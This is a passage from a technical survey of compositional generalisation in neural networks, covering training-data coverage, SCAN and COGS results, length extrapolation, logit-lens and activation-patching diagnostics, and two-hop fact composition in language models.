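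so three familiar combinations determine a fourth. If the colour and shape vectors are also sufficiently independent (together they must span $2n-1$ dimensions), a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can be correct on all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means training on 20 of the 100 combinations.

It matters which 20 they are, because the training cells have to be linked, directly or through others. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and red and green occur only with circles and squares, while blue and yellow occur only with triangles and stars. Each value appears in two combinations, but no chain of familiar combinations connects red to triangles, so the equation above can't be applied.

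The result also concerns a classifier on top of a network that already has the right structure. The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch developed a strongly linear structure only when training covered more than about three quarters of the grid. Two combinations per value are enough to fit a classifier to such a representation, but these experiments provide no evidence that a network can learn the representation itself from so few.

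#### Image generators

Sethi and colleagues compare quantity and variety more cleanly. They trained image generators on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images combining colours and shapes, and varied coverage, the share of combinations included in training. Higher coverage improved accuracy on withheld combinations at every dataset size, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding images without changing coverage gave no consistent improvement.

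They also varied the numbers of colours and shapes, with about 15,000 training images each time. The best guide to accuracy was the average number of training combinations per shape:

| Combinations per shape | Settings tested | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38–42% |
| 4 | 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 6 | 100% |

These results do not establish six as a general threshold. Several of the settings had only one run, and runs varied widely in the two settings that averaged near 40%. The total number of combinations also predicted accuracy almost as well as the number per shape ($R^2$ of 0.60 and 0.62, with only twelve settings to fit).

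Raising coverage, the share of combinations included in training, helped with most other pairs of properties. When Sethi and colleagues raised it from 25% to 75%, the generators drew the right number of objects in 97% of withheld colour–number combinations, up from 38%. But every combination had the same number of images, so raising coverage also raised the total number of training images. Shape and number together were an exception. At 75% coverage, the generators got the shapes right only 10% of the time on withheld combinations, no better than at 25%, although they were perfect on the training combinations. Most of the failed pictures contained objects that touched and merged.

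### New verbs for SCAN

Earlier work on language found that more varied training data helps even when it provides no further evidence about the withheld combinations. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) used SCAN's "jump" split, where "jump" occurs in training only by itself. They added commands with new verbs, but none that combined "jump" with other words. A small Transformer's accuracy on the withheld "jump" commands was 3.5% with the original training set, 77.4% with twice as much variety and 99.7% with 20 times as much.

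The larger training sets had more examples as well as more verbs, so Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects. The table shows exact-match accuracy on a SCAN split that withholds "around right" and on a compositional split of GeoQuery. All models trained for the same number of steps.

| Training data | SCAN | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9% | 42.4% |
| 2 times the variety | 73.0% | 45.9% |
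| 20 times the variety, but no more examples than in the row above | 96.1% | 43.6% |
| 20 times the variety, all examples | 99.4% | 47.9% |

On SCAN, most of the improvement came from variety. On GeoQuery, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and spreading the same number of examples over more parts gave no clear benefit. Increasing the variety to 200 times the original lowered accuracy to 45.7%.

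Zhou and colleagues argue that variety makes memorising harder. A network can easily store a few thousand commands whole, but storing every command for hundreds of verbs takes much more capacity than learning the rule. They tested this by making memorisation easier. For the first fifth of training, the model saw only a fifth of the GeoQuery examples, and the rest were then added gradually. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 24.8%. When the model saw only a fifth of the parts during that period, accuracy fell to 1.7%. The final training set was the same in all three cases, so the number of combinations in it can't explain the difference.

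Another of their experiments is even harder to explain by coverage. They copied SCAN's whole vocabulary up to 200 times, so that "walk left" also appeared as "walk2 left2", and no example mixed words from different copies. The copies added no information about the original words, yet accuracy on "around right" rose from 19.9% to 95.5%.

### The case for scale

Early results on scaling data and models were discouraging. *\*-CFQ* (2020) extended the CFQ questions and found that more training data kept reducing errors, but compositional generalisation remained difficult at every training size. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues in which larger pretrained models, after finetuning, did no better than smaller ones on compositional splits, or did worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones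 did better, but smaller finetuned models still outperformed them.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the strongest case that ordinary networks can succeed through scale. Their tasks combine up to $K$ of $M$ modules, each of which is a matrix of weights $\Theta_m$. A task adds its modules together, with strengths $z_m$, to form a small network:

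$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{m} z_m\,\Theta_m\,x\Bigr)$$

Here $\Omega$ is an output matrix that all tasks share, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A plain multilayer network receives $x$ and a description of the task, and has to predict $f_z(x)$. It succeeded on withheld combinations of modules when it was trained on enough tasks. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so it needed a smaller share of them as their number grew.

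Larger models also did better when there was enough data, which is perhaps surprising because a larger network can memorise more tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons a network needs to approximate all the tasks grows only linearly with $M$, whereas memorising every combination requires exponentially many. The theorem does not show that training will find this compact solution.

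Their results come with conditions on the training data:

- Every module has to occur in training.
- The modules have to be connected. If one group of modules never occurs together with the rest, different rules can fit the same training data. This is the problem of the two separate blocks of colours and shapes again.
- No module should be rare. A few very common modules did no harm, but a few rarely seen ones clearly lowered performance.

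The experiments also generated fresh inputs throughout training, so examples of each task never ran out. On the data side, Redhardt and colleagues scaled the number of distinct tasks. Their results agree with Uselis and Sethi's that more combinations help, but provide little evidence on whether adding examples of the same combinations does. All the data were synthetic, and Redhardt and colleagues consider it an open question which real-world training sets meet these conditions.

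### Where the results conflict

The share of the grid that training has to cover varies between studies. Uselis and colleagues needed more than three quarters for high accuracy, the robot needed a quarter, and the share in Redhardt's experiments could keep shrinking. The results differ partly because the same share can contain very different numbers of combinations. Choosing 3 of 32 modules gives 4,960 combinations, so training on 1% of them means about 50 tasks, with each module appearing in fewer than five on average. Choosing 6 of 32 gives 906,192 combinations, and 1% of those puts each module in about 1,700 tasks on average.

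*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) shows the same effect in a robot experiment with verbs, adjectives and nouns. Training always covered a third of the combinations. Success on the held-out combinations was 85.1% with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but only 29% with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. Each verb occurred in about ten training combinations with the larger vocabulary and about four with the smaller one. It is therefore better to report the number of training combinations per part alongside the percentage of combinations covered.

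The evidence on model size also seems to conflict. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* studies tasks of the form $f_2(f_1(x_1,x_2),x_3)$, where both functions are random tables over $n$ symbols. The number of training examples needed for near-perfect accuracy on new combinations grew roughly as $n^{2.26}$, so doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. The exponent stayed the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might still need fewer examples by a constant factor, but the number it needs grows at the same rate. In Redhardt's tasks, by contrast, increasing model size helped once there was enough data. Those tasks also have a smooth additive structure that a network can exploit, which random tables lack.

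Some failures persist even when training includes most of the possible combinations. If $x_2$ also feeds directly into $f_2$, two pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ with the same intermediate result are no longer interchangeable, because $x_2$ affects the answer in a second way. In this case, models did poorly on new combinations even after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible ones, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was not much better. One model reached 96% accuracy, but only after 36,000 epochs.

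The training method can also affect whether a model generalises when coverage is identical. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained several image generators on the same subset of combinations of three two-valued properties. Generators that predicted continuous values learned to produce withheld combinations, including those that differed from every training combination in two properties. A generator that predicted discrete codes struggled with these, and replacing its discrete output with a continuous one greatly improved its performance. When they randomly left out each property's label 10% of the time, the generator failed on several withheld combinations, even though the training images still covered the same combinations as before.

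## Finding where the transfer breaks

Two models can train on the same combinations but differ widely on the withheld ones, so a low score on withheld combinations does not show what went wrong. A model may work out the right answer but stop writing too early. It may lack a skill that the task needs, or have every skill it needs but use the wrong one. In a task with several steps, it may complete one step and fail at the next. Separate tests exist for these faults, and the easiest to run change only how the experimenter reads the output.

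### Supplying the output length

A model that produces its output one symbol at a time must also predict when to stop, usually by producing an end marker. In SCAN's length split, the training outputs have at most 22 actions and the test outputs are longer. A model that has learned to stop by the 22nd action scores zero on exact match in the test set, even if each action it produces is correct.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested models' ability to generate the right content separately from their ability to predict where the output ends. At test time, they blocked the end marker and cut the output at the correct length. They also trained models without an end marker, which are usable only if someone supplies the length.

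Supplying the output length at test time raised a Transformer's accuracy from 0% to 53%, and training it without the end marker raised accuracy to 58%. For a recurrent network, supplying the length raised accuracy only from 16% to 18%, but training without the marker raised it to 61%. Testing only with the length supplied would have hidden the recurrent network's problem with stopping, because learning when to stop had also damaged the rest of what the network did. Once the end marker became the network's most likely output, its internal state stayed in one place, and if it was prevented from stopping, it repeated the last action or wrote unrelated ones.

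The test also reveals part of the answer by stopping the model's output at the correct length. "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left twice" takes 16 and "walk around left thrice" takes 24. A model that keeps repeating the eight actions until it is stopped will get the "thrice" command right even if it hasn't learned what "thrice" means. About 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this kind, and the training set contains none. The network scored 61%, so it got at least half of these commands right, and Newman and colleagues observed that it did so by repeating the last few actions as needed.

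Csordás and colleagues removed much of the failure without supplying the length. They blamed absolute position encodings, which label each symbol by its place in the sequence, so that a long output contains labels the network never met in training. Relative encodings represent the distance between symbols instead. The table shows exact match on SCAN for different limits on the length of training outputs:

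| Transformer | 22 actions | 24 | 26 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues: standard | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| – length supplied | 53% | 51% | 76% | 57% |
| – no end marker in training, length supplied | 58% | 54% | 82% | 85% |
| Csordás and colleagues: absolute positions | 0% | 4% | 29% | 8% |
| – relative positions | 20% | 12% | 61% | 100% |
| – relative positions, shared layers | 20% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

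Relative positions solve the problem completely at a limit of 28. At a limit of 26, only the network that reuses the same layers reaches 100%, compared with 21% when it uses absolute positions.

The low scores at 22 and 24 are caused by how the phrase "around left thrice" appears in training, not by length. At a limit of 22, the phrase is missing from the training data. About a fifth of the test commands do not contain it, so a network that has no trouble with length but cannot handle the phrase should score about 20%. At 24, the phrase appears in the training data only as a complete command, much like "jump" in the original SCAN test. From 25 upwards, it also occurs next to other commands, and accuracy rises quickly. SCAN's standard length split therefore tests both length and a withheld combination, and better position encodings help only with length.

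Training without the end marker may help less on natural language. When Newman and colleagues repeated their experiment on German-to-English translation, removing the marker gave no consistent improvement. They suspect that ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

### One demonstration of each task

If the output format is not at fault, the model may lack a skill, or have it but fail to use it when the instruction is new. In the robot experiments, a policy trained on four of the 64 tasks failed at almost all the others, even though those four included every object, container and button. Wang and colleagues then finetuned this policy on a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks for 5,000 steps, a twentieth of the original training. Its success rate on the 60 tasks outside the original training set rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch with the same total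 budget did much worse.

So the original policy must already have learned much of what it needed, such as how to grasp each object and press each button. Wang and colleagues conclude that it could not yet choose the right behaviour when given an unfamiliar instruction.

The 54.7% does not measure compositional generalisation, because after finetuning the 60 tasks are no longer unseen. The demonstrations may also have taught some skills. Each object, container and button appears in 16 of the 64 demonstrations. In the four original tasks, each object always went into the same container, so carrying it to any other container required a new movement as well as a new reading of the instruction. The comparison with training from scratch shows that the earlier training mattered a great deal, but not that the model had lacked only selection.

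A stricter version finetunes on the 16-task design in which every pair of parts occurs once. At least 44 tasks then have no demonstration in either training stage. Wang and colleagues report a similar trend with this set, which worked better than random sets of tasks with the same number of demonstrations. Their policy that received only the instruction for its current stage succeeded without additional demonstrations, which supports the same conclusion.

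A fall in success after such finetuning does not show that a skill is missing. The policy trained on the 16-task design already handled new combinations well, but finetuning it on 64 demonstrations made it worse, probably through overfitting.

Testing the parts alone, in the same format as the full task, is also useful. The instruction for the two-object robot task does not specify the first container. When Wang and colleagues left the container out of the instruction in a one-object task, success fell from 71% to 50%. Some of the failures in the two-object task therefore probably come from this ambiguity rather than from new combinations.

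### Reading the intermediate answer

Two-hop questions let an experimenter check which step fails, because the correct intermediate answer is known. For "In what year was Barack's wife born?", the intermediate answer is Michelle. The model never writes this name, so the experimenter has to look for it inside the network.

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the input and updates it in every layer. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the vector into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies this calculation early, to the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

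$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here "norm" is the network's final rescaling step, $U$ is its output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. For the input "Barack, wife, born in", the experimenter checks whether the most probable word is "Michelle" at the position of "wife" and "1964" at the position of "born in".

Kohli and colleagues took such readings at each of the three stages in their training curves. They compared a model that passes twice through four layers with an ordinary eight-layer transformer. When the models had only memorised the training questions, they answered them correctly, but the intermediate entity was not reliably readable. Once they could answer new questions about familiar facts, the entity appeared in earlier layers and the final answer in later ones. The model with reused layers eventually showed the same pattern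 for facts that had occurred only in isolation. The ordinary transformer also recovered the intermediate entity for these facts but never the final answer, so it fails at the second step.

A word may be readable at some layer without affecting the answer. To check this, Kohli and colleagues used *activation patching*: they changed the start of the question, which made the answer wrong, then restored a single internal vector from the original run and measured how much of the correct prediction returned. For familiar facts, the intermediate entity became readable around layer 5 of the ordinary transformer, and restoring the vector at these layers helped recover the answer. For isolated facts, the entity became readable only from layer 7, which leaves at most one more layer for the second step.

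This suggests that the intermediate entity arrives too late. Ye and colleagues' results favour the earlier explanation, that the later layers never store the isolated fact, because their ordinary transformer learned to answer questions in which only the first fact had been isolated. If late arrival always prevented a correct answer, the transformer should have failed on those questions too. But the two studies used different models, so both causes may contribute.

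A negative reading from the logit lens is weaker evidence than a positive one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method gave implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Earlier layers may represent a word differently from the last layer, so the final calculation can miss information that is present. The network may have computed who Barack's wife is even if the logit lens does not show "Michelle".

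### Putting single facts in the second position

If an ordinary transformer fails because it has never used the isolated facts in the second step, a change to the training data might be enough to fix it. Venuto and Venuto (2026) tested this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They took each single fact and added a second copy with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
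|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Michelle | born in | | 1964 |
| Two-hop question | Barack | wife | born in | 1964 |
| Single fact with placeholder | placeholder | Michelle | born in | 1964 |

The placeholder moves "born in" to the third position, where it appears in the two-hop question, and "Michelle" to the second, where the logit lens shows the intermediate entity. The new examples contain no additional combinations of facts.

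The model was an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on 200 entities with 20 facts each. As in the earlier two-hop experiments, 5% of the facts never occurred in a two-hop training question. With the original data, accuracy on questions that combined two of these facts stayed near zero. With the added copies, it rose to 100% after a long delay.

Three further experiments each left out one ingredient:

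- **No copies of the familiar facts.** The isolated facts still had copies with the placeholder, but the facts used in two-hop training questions did not. The model failed on the compositional test.
- **Copies of only some isolated facts.** Accuracy rose only part of the way.
- **No two-hop training questions.** The model failed on all two-hop questions, including those about familiar facts.

The first of these results is the most informative, because it shows that putting an isolated fact in the right position is not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the model needs the familiar facts to connect the two formats. On their account, the model learns from the two-hop questions how to use the familiar facts in the second step, and it also sees them in the placeholder format. It can then treat the isolated facts, which share that format, in the same way. This plausibly explains all three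 results, but the only evidence for it is accuracy. The "fake grokking" runs showed that accuracy can rise late to a high level without the intended intermediate step, so a logit-lens reading of the successful model would be a useful check.

Kohli and colleagues overcame the failure of ordinary transformers on this kind of data by reusing layers, whereas Venuto and Venuto did so with separate layers by changing the examples. Separate layers therefore do not prevent a transformer from learning the task, though they make it harder to learn from the original data.

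On a larger dataset, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on the isolated facts began to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training ended. Adding copies of only some isolated facts no longer helped within that time. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing resources to test this. The method also depends on knowing exactly where each step takes place in the input, which is rarely possible with ordinary text.

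### Structured representations

One might hope to skip these tests and check directly whether a network represents its input as a combination of parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They test whether a network's internal vectors fit a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1990. It describes a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as words, each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object:

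$$E = W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Bigr) + b$$

The vectors $f_i$ and $r_i$ represent a filler and its role, $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, $W$ stretches and rotates the result, and $b$ shifts it.

The roles distinguish strings that contain the same letters in different orders. If the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, then CA becomes $3(1,0) + 1(0,1) = (3,1)$ and AC becomes $(1,3)$. Adding the letter values without roles would give 4 for both.

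McCoy and colleagues fit the formula to the vectors a trained network produces. They then replace each vector with the formula's output, pass it to the part of the network that produces the answer, and count how often the whole answer is still right. For networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, average accuracy was at least 97% for every design and task when the formula used roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, a formula that ignored order also fitted well.

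The formula also fitted seven large language models. McCoy and colleagues could edit a model's internal vectors so that it behaved as if "clever" described the lawyer in a sentence rather than the doctor. They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still predicted the vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

This last experiment resembles a compositional split, but McCoy and colleagues withheld the combination only from the formula. The language model had presumably been trained on many sentences about scientists doing things. The experiment shows that the model encodes words and roles in a regular way, but not that it would correctly encode a combination missing from its own training data. The list networks had also already succeeded on their tasks, so the results cannot show whether structure is sufficient for success.

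The two-hop experiments suggest that recovering the intermediate entity is not enough to answer the question. The ordinary transformer in Kohli's experiments represented the right entity but could not use it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports the same gap between recovering the entity and using it in models that reuse their layers. In that paper, He and colleagues define a *generalisation circuit* as a path through the network that reaches the answer by recovering the intermediate entity. For questions about isolated facts, the model began to recover this entity consistently within about 300,000 training steps, but its use of the entity to find the answer stabilised only after about a million.

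Even the finished circuit failed when the second step required a new fact, even though the logit lens showed that the model had found the correct intermediate entity. Reusing layers should make a fact available at both steps, so where the fact is stored cannot fully explain the failure. The model may have learned to retrieve the new fact when given the entity's name as input, but not from the internal vector that the first step produces. To use new facts in the second step, it needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

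One model succeeded sooner because its training questions used the isolated facts in both positions. It formed the same circuit as the slower model and was no better or worse at using new facts, so the long delay did not produce a more general ability. He and colleagues interpret delayed generalisation as the model gradually connecting more stored facts to a path it had already built for familiar ones.

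### Predicting errors from angles

The arrangement of a model's internal vectors may help explain why it succeeds on some withheld combinations and fails on others. *Adversarial Concept Search*, which Harvard's Kempner Institute presented on its research blog in November 2026, predicts errors from the angles between the vectors for the parts, without running the model on the combinations.

The idea rests on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If two active features lie at an angle $\theta$, a later layer can still read one without the other, but this multiplies any noise by $1/\sin\theta$. The factor is 1 at 90 degrees, 2 at 30 degrees and almost 6 at 10 degrees. Features that point in similar directions should therefore be harder to combine reliably.

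For a set $S$ of features with directions $a_i$, the paper defines *compositional interference* as

$$CI = \max_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\ j\neq i} |\cos(a_i,a_j)|.$$

With two features, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at 90 degrees and about 0.43 at 30 degrees. To predict performance on "birth year of the author of *1984*", the experimenter runs the model on "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately and compares the two vectors. Prompts of the same type tend to have similar vectors whatever their content, so the experimenter subtracts the average vector for each type before comparing them.

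On SCAN, small Transformers made more errors on commands whose words had higher interference. The paper's checks suggest that neither command length nor how often words occurred together explains this. For two-hop questions, the paper included only cases in which the language model could answer both single questions, which rules out missing facts as a cause. Across questions grouped by interference, the correlation between interference and Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was −0.855. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results.

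The method also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. It compared the vector for the English question with a set of directions typical of text in the other language. For Llama-3.2-3B, the predictions beat the baseline in every language. For Qwen2.5-14B, they beat it in every language except Chinese, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and does not need to combine a fact learned in English with the Chinese language.

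These are only correlations, because nobody changed an angle and observed whether the errors changed with it. Closely aligned vectors could be a symptom of some other difficulty. The method also needs results on some combinations before it can predict others, because the researchers used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to read. On SCAN, they tested the ranking only for models with accuracy between 20% and 99%. When a model fails on every withheld combination, there are no differences between combinations to predict, so the tests for output length or individual steps are more useful. When performance is mixed, an experimenter can use interference to help decide which combinations to test or collect first.

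### Matching tests to symptoms

Each conclusion in the table applies only if the test gives the stated result. The opposite result is often much less informative, as with the recurrent network that seemed not to improve when given the correct length.

| Symptom | Test | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on outputs longer than those in training | Supply the correct length, and also train without an end marker | If accuracy rises, the model's only problem is not wrong content. Part of the gain may come from the length itself |
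| Parts work in familiar tasks, but nearly all new tasks fail | Finetune on one demonstration per task, and compare with training from scratch | If finetuning does far better, the earlier training did not leave the model without useful skills |
| The model knows both facts but fails the two-hop question | Look for the intermediate entity with the logit lens, and confirm its effect by activation patching | If the entity is present and affects the answer, the first step is not what fails |
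| Facts seen only in isolation fail in the second step | Add copies of all single facts in the second-step position | If accuracy rises, the architecture does not make the task impossible |
| Accuracy on withheld combinations is high | Teach the model new facts and test them in both steps | If either step fails, the model has not learned a fully general rule |
| Some withheld combinations work and others fail | Compare the angles between the vectors for their parts | If interference predicts the errors, they are not randomly distributed. The cause remains open |

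## Testing a pretrained model whose training data are unknown

An experimenter can keep "jump twice" out of the SCAN examples used to finetune a language model, but if the model was pretrained on much of the web, its pretraining data probably contain that phrase. They probably also contain sentences in which a hedgehog is the object, a combination that COGS withholds. They may even contain the benchmarks themselves, since both are public. A high score on the withheld combinations may therefore come partly from memory.

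### Replacing the hedgehog

Najoung Kim and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They used T5-base, a model pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They finetuned it on versions of COGS in which they had replaced the controlled words, such as "hedgehog". One version used invented strings such as "bahufowu", which a search had confirmed do not occur in T5's pretraining text. Another used new vocabulary symbols, each starting with a random vector. As a control, Kim and colleagues also tested each controlled word in its familiar role, for example as the subject of a new sentence when it had been a subject in training.

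| Controlled words | All withheld combinations | Known structures only | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New symbols | 32% | 37% | 79% |

They conclude that the original 83% overestimates compositional generalisation, by 14 to 19 points when measured with the invented strings and by about 51 with the new symbols. The control suggests that these two drops in accuracy have different causes. The model handled the strings at least as well in new roles as in familiar ones, so its difficulty was with the strange words themselves. With the symbols, accuracy fell from 79% to 37% when the role changed, so the model did fail to combine them with new roles.

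Pretraining seems to have made the symbols harder to use. A smaller T5 scored 75% on them with no pretraining and 28% with full pretraining, perhaps because the symbols' random vectors fit badly into a network adapted to other words. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the replacement to suit the research question. Invented strings resemble the unfamiliar words found in ordinary use, while new symbols are the better test for a system that must learn new entities.

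When Sun and colleagues replaced words in a similar way, accuracy dropped sharply for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. Renaming entities is another partial remedy. CFQ uses placeholders such as M0 and M1 for entities, so a model cannot answer from memorised facts about who directed a film, but its pretraining data may still contain many combinations of the relations between entities.

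Pretraining has benefits beyond exposure to the test words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on program code, improved scores on SCAN and COGS, although both benchmarks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores. Russin and colleagues suggest that language pretraining works partly as *metalearning*, or learning to learn, which would help a model with combinations it has never read.

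### What pretraining and prompting changed

The first results with pretrained models were mixed. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) finetuned T5 models on SCAN and CFQ. Pretraining brought accuracy close to 100% on SCAN's "jump" split but lowered it by an average of 8.5% on the length split. On CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, the largest T5 reached 42.1%, up from a previous best of 18.9%.

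The 42.1% also depended on a simpler output format. The question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" needs four database clauses, one for each pair. Furrer and colleagues had the model write "{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}" instead, and a program expanded this into the four clauses. They suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model substitute similar words, because it gives those words similar internal vectors. That would explain why the gain was largest for a single new verb, and why the gains on CFQ were limited to lengths seen in training.

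*Least-to-most prompting*, introduced in 2022, can improve results without changing the model's weights. The prompt contains worked examples that break a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order, using each answer in the next step. For "look around right thrice and walk", a model could first translate "look around right", then "look around right thrice", then "walk", and join the results. Each step is short even if the command is long. But the examples show the model how to divide the problem, so success does not show that it could have worked out the division itself.

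More recent results are still uneven. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare a COGS task that models generally solve with one on which no current model makes any progress. They argue that the difference reflects properties of the tasks themselves. Results also depend on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reports better results from rewarding correct final outputs than from supervised finetuning, which tended to overfit the most frequent combinations.

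The same doubt about what a model saw in training applies to image models. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. On artificial data with known training pairings, accuracy fell steadily as the test moved from seen pairings to partly and then fully unseen ones. For three public benchmarks, they had to use overlap with COCO, another captioned dataset, as a stand-in for overlap with the training data. This method can suggest that a score depends on familiar pairings, but it can't prove that a pairing was absent from training.

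### Knowing two facts without combining them

Two-hop questions allow a test that doesn't require a list of the training data, because the experimenter can ask for each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with formalising the *compositionality gap*, in which a model answers both single questions correctly but fails on the combined one. As a rate, it is

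$$G = 1 - P(\text{combined answer right} \mid \text{both single answers right}).$$

$G$ is different from the similarly named compositional gap, which is the gap between performance on familiar and withheld combinations. Measuring $G$ does not require withholding any combinations from training, so the combined answer may have appeared in the model's training data.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a recent measurement for three small models on 20 pairs of facts:

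| Model | First fact right | Second fact right | Combined, first phrasing | Combined, second phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

For Qwen, $G$ is 40% with one phrasing and 30% with the other. A typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. With 20 questions, a gap of 40% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so these figures are too imprecise to rank the models.

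*Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer to a single-fact question doesn't show that the model can reliably recall the fact. Suppose a model recalls any fact on 80% of attempts, independently each time. It will answer a question that combines two facts correctly only $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the time, even if it always combines them correctly. The measured 36% gap would come entirely from unreliable recall. Asking each single-fact question several times, in different wordings, reduces this problem.

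The opposite error is to mistake a shortcut for composition. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" because her name and that country often occur together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* When the training data are hidden, researchers can only judge whether the two probably appeared together.

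#### Answering at once and reasoning in steps

A model that can write out its reasoning can split a two-hop question into two single questions. To test whether it can combine facts without doing so, the experimenter has to require an immediate answer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, required immediate answers to questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Each question type had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

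In results from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. The results show clear progress on immediate answers, though Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Gemini got the two higher scores when the numbers from 1 to 300 were appended to the question. This filler contains no information but lets the model do more computation before it answers. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning and instead rejected responses that contained visible reasoning, so there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. The scores are accuracies rather than values of $G$, and some errors may come from facts that the model could not recall.

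Chaining facts was much harder for Opus 4.5 than recalling two facts and adding them. It got 85.7% right on sums such as the atomic number of one element plus the age at which someone died. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3%. But when the prompt contained tables with all the relevant facts and repeated the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three facts perfectly. So the difficulty is largely in chaining facts that the model has to recall from its weights.

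Even a correct immediate answer does not show how the model computed it. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) treat it as an open question whether models that solve compositional tasks do so compositionally.

### Teaching the model new facts

Finetuning on invented facts gives the experimenter more control, because the model cannot have read the combined answer before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports such experiments with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed with one invented fact and one they already knew. Success in these tests is strong evidence of composition, but failure is harder to interpret because a model may store facts from finetuning differently from those it learned in pretraining.

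The strictest design controls pretraining too. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text stated single facts about everyone, but included statements combining two facts for only one group of people. They then finetuned the models on questions about some people from that group.

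A model based on the Llama design correctly answered 77% of two-hop questions about the remaining people in the first group. For the second group, it correctly answered 99% of single questions but only 1% of two-hop ones. None of the nine ways of writing the combined statements raised the second group's two-hop score above 2%. When used alone, statements that left out the intermediate person's name helped with the first group, but statements that included it did not.

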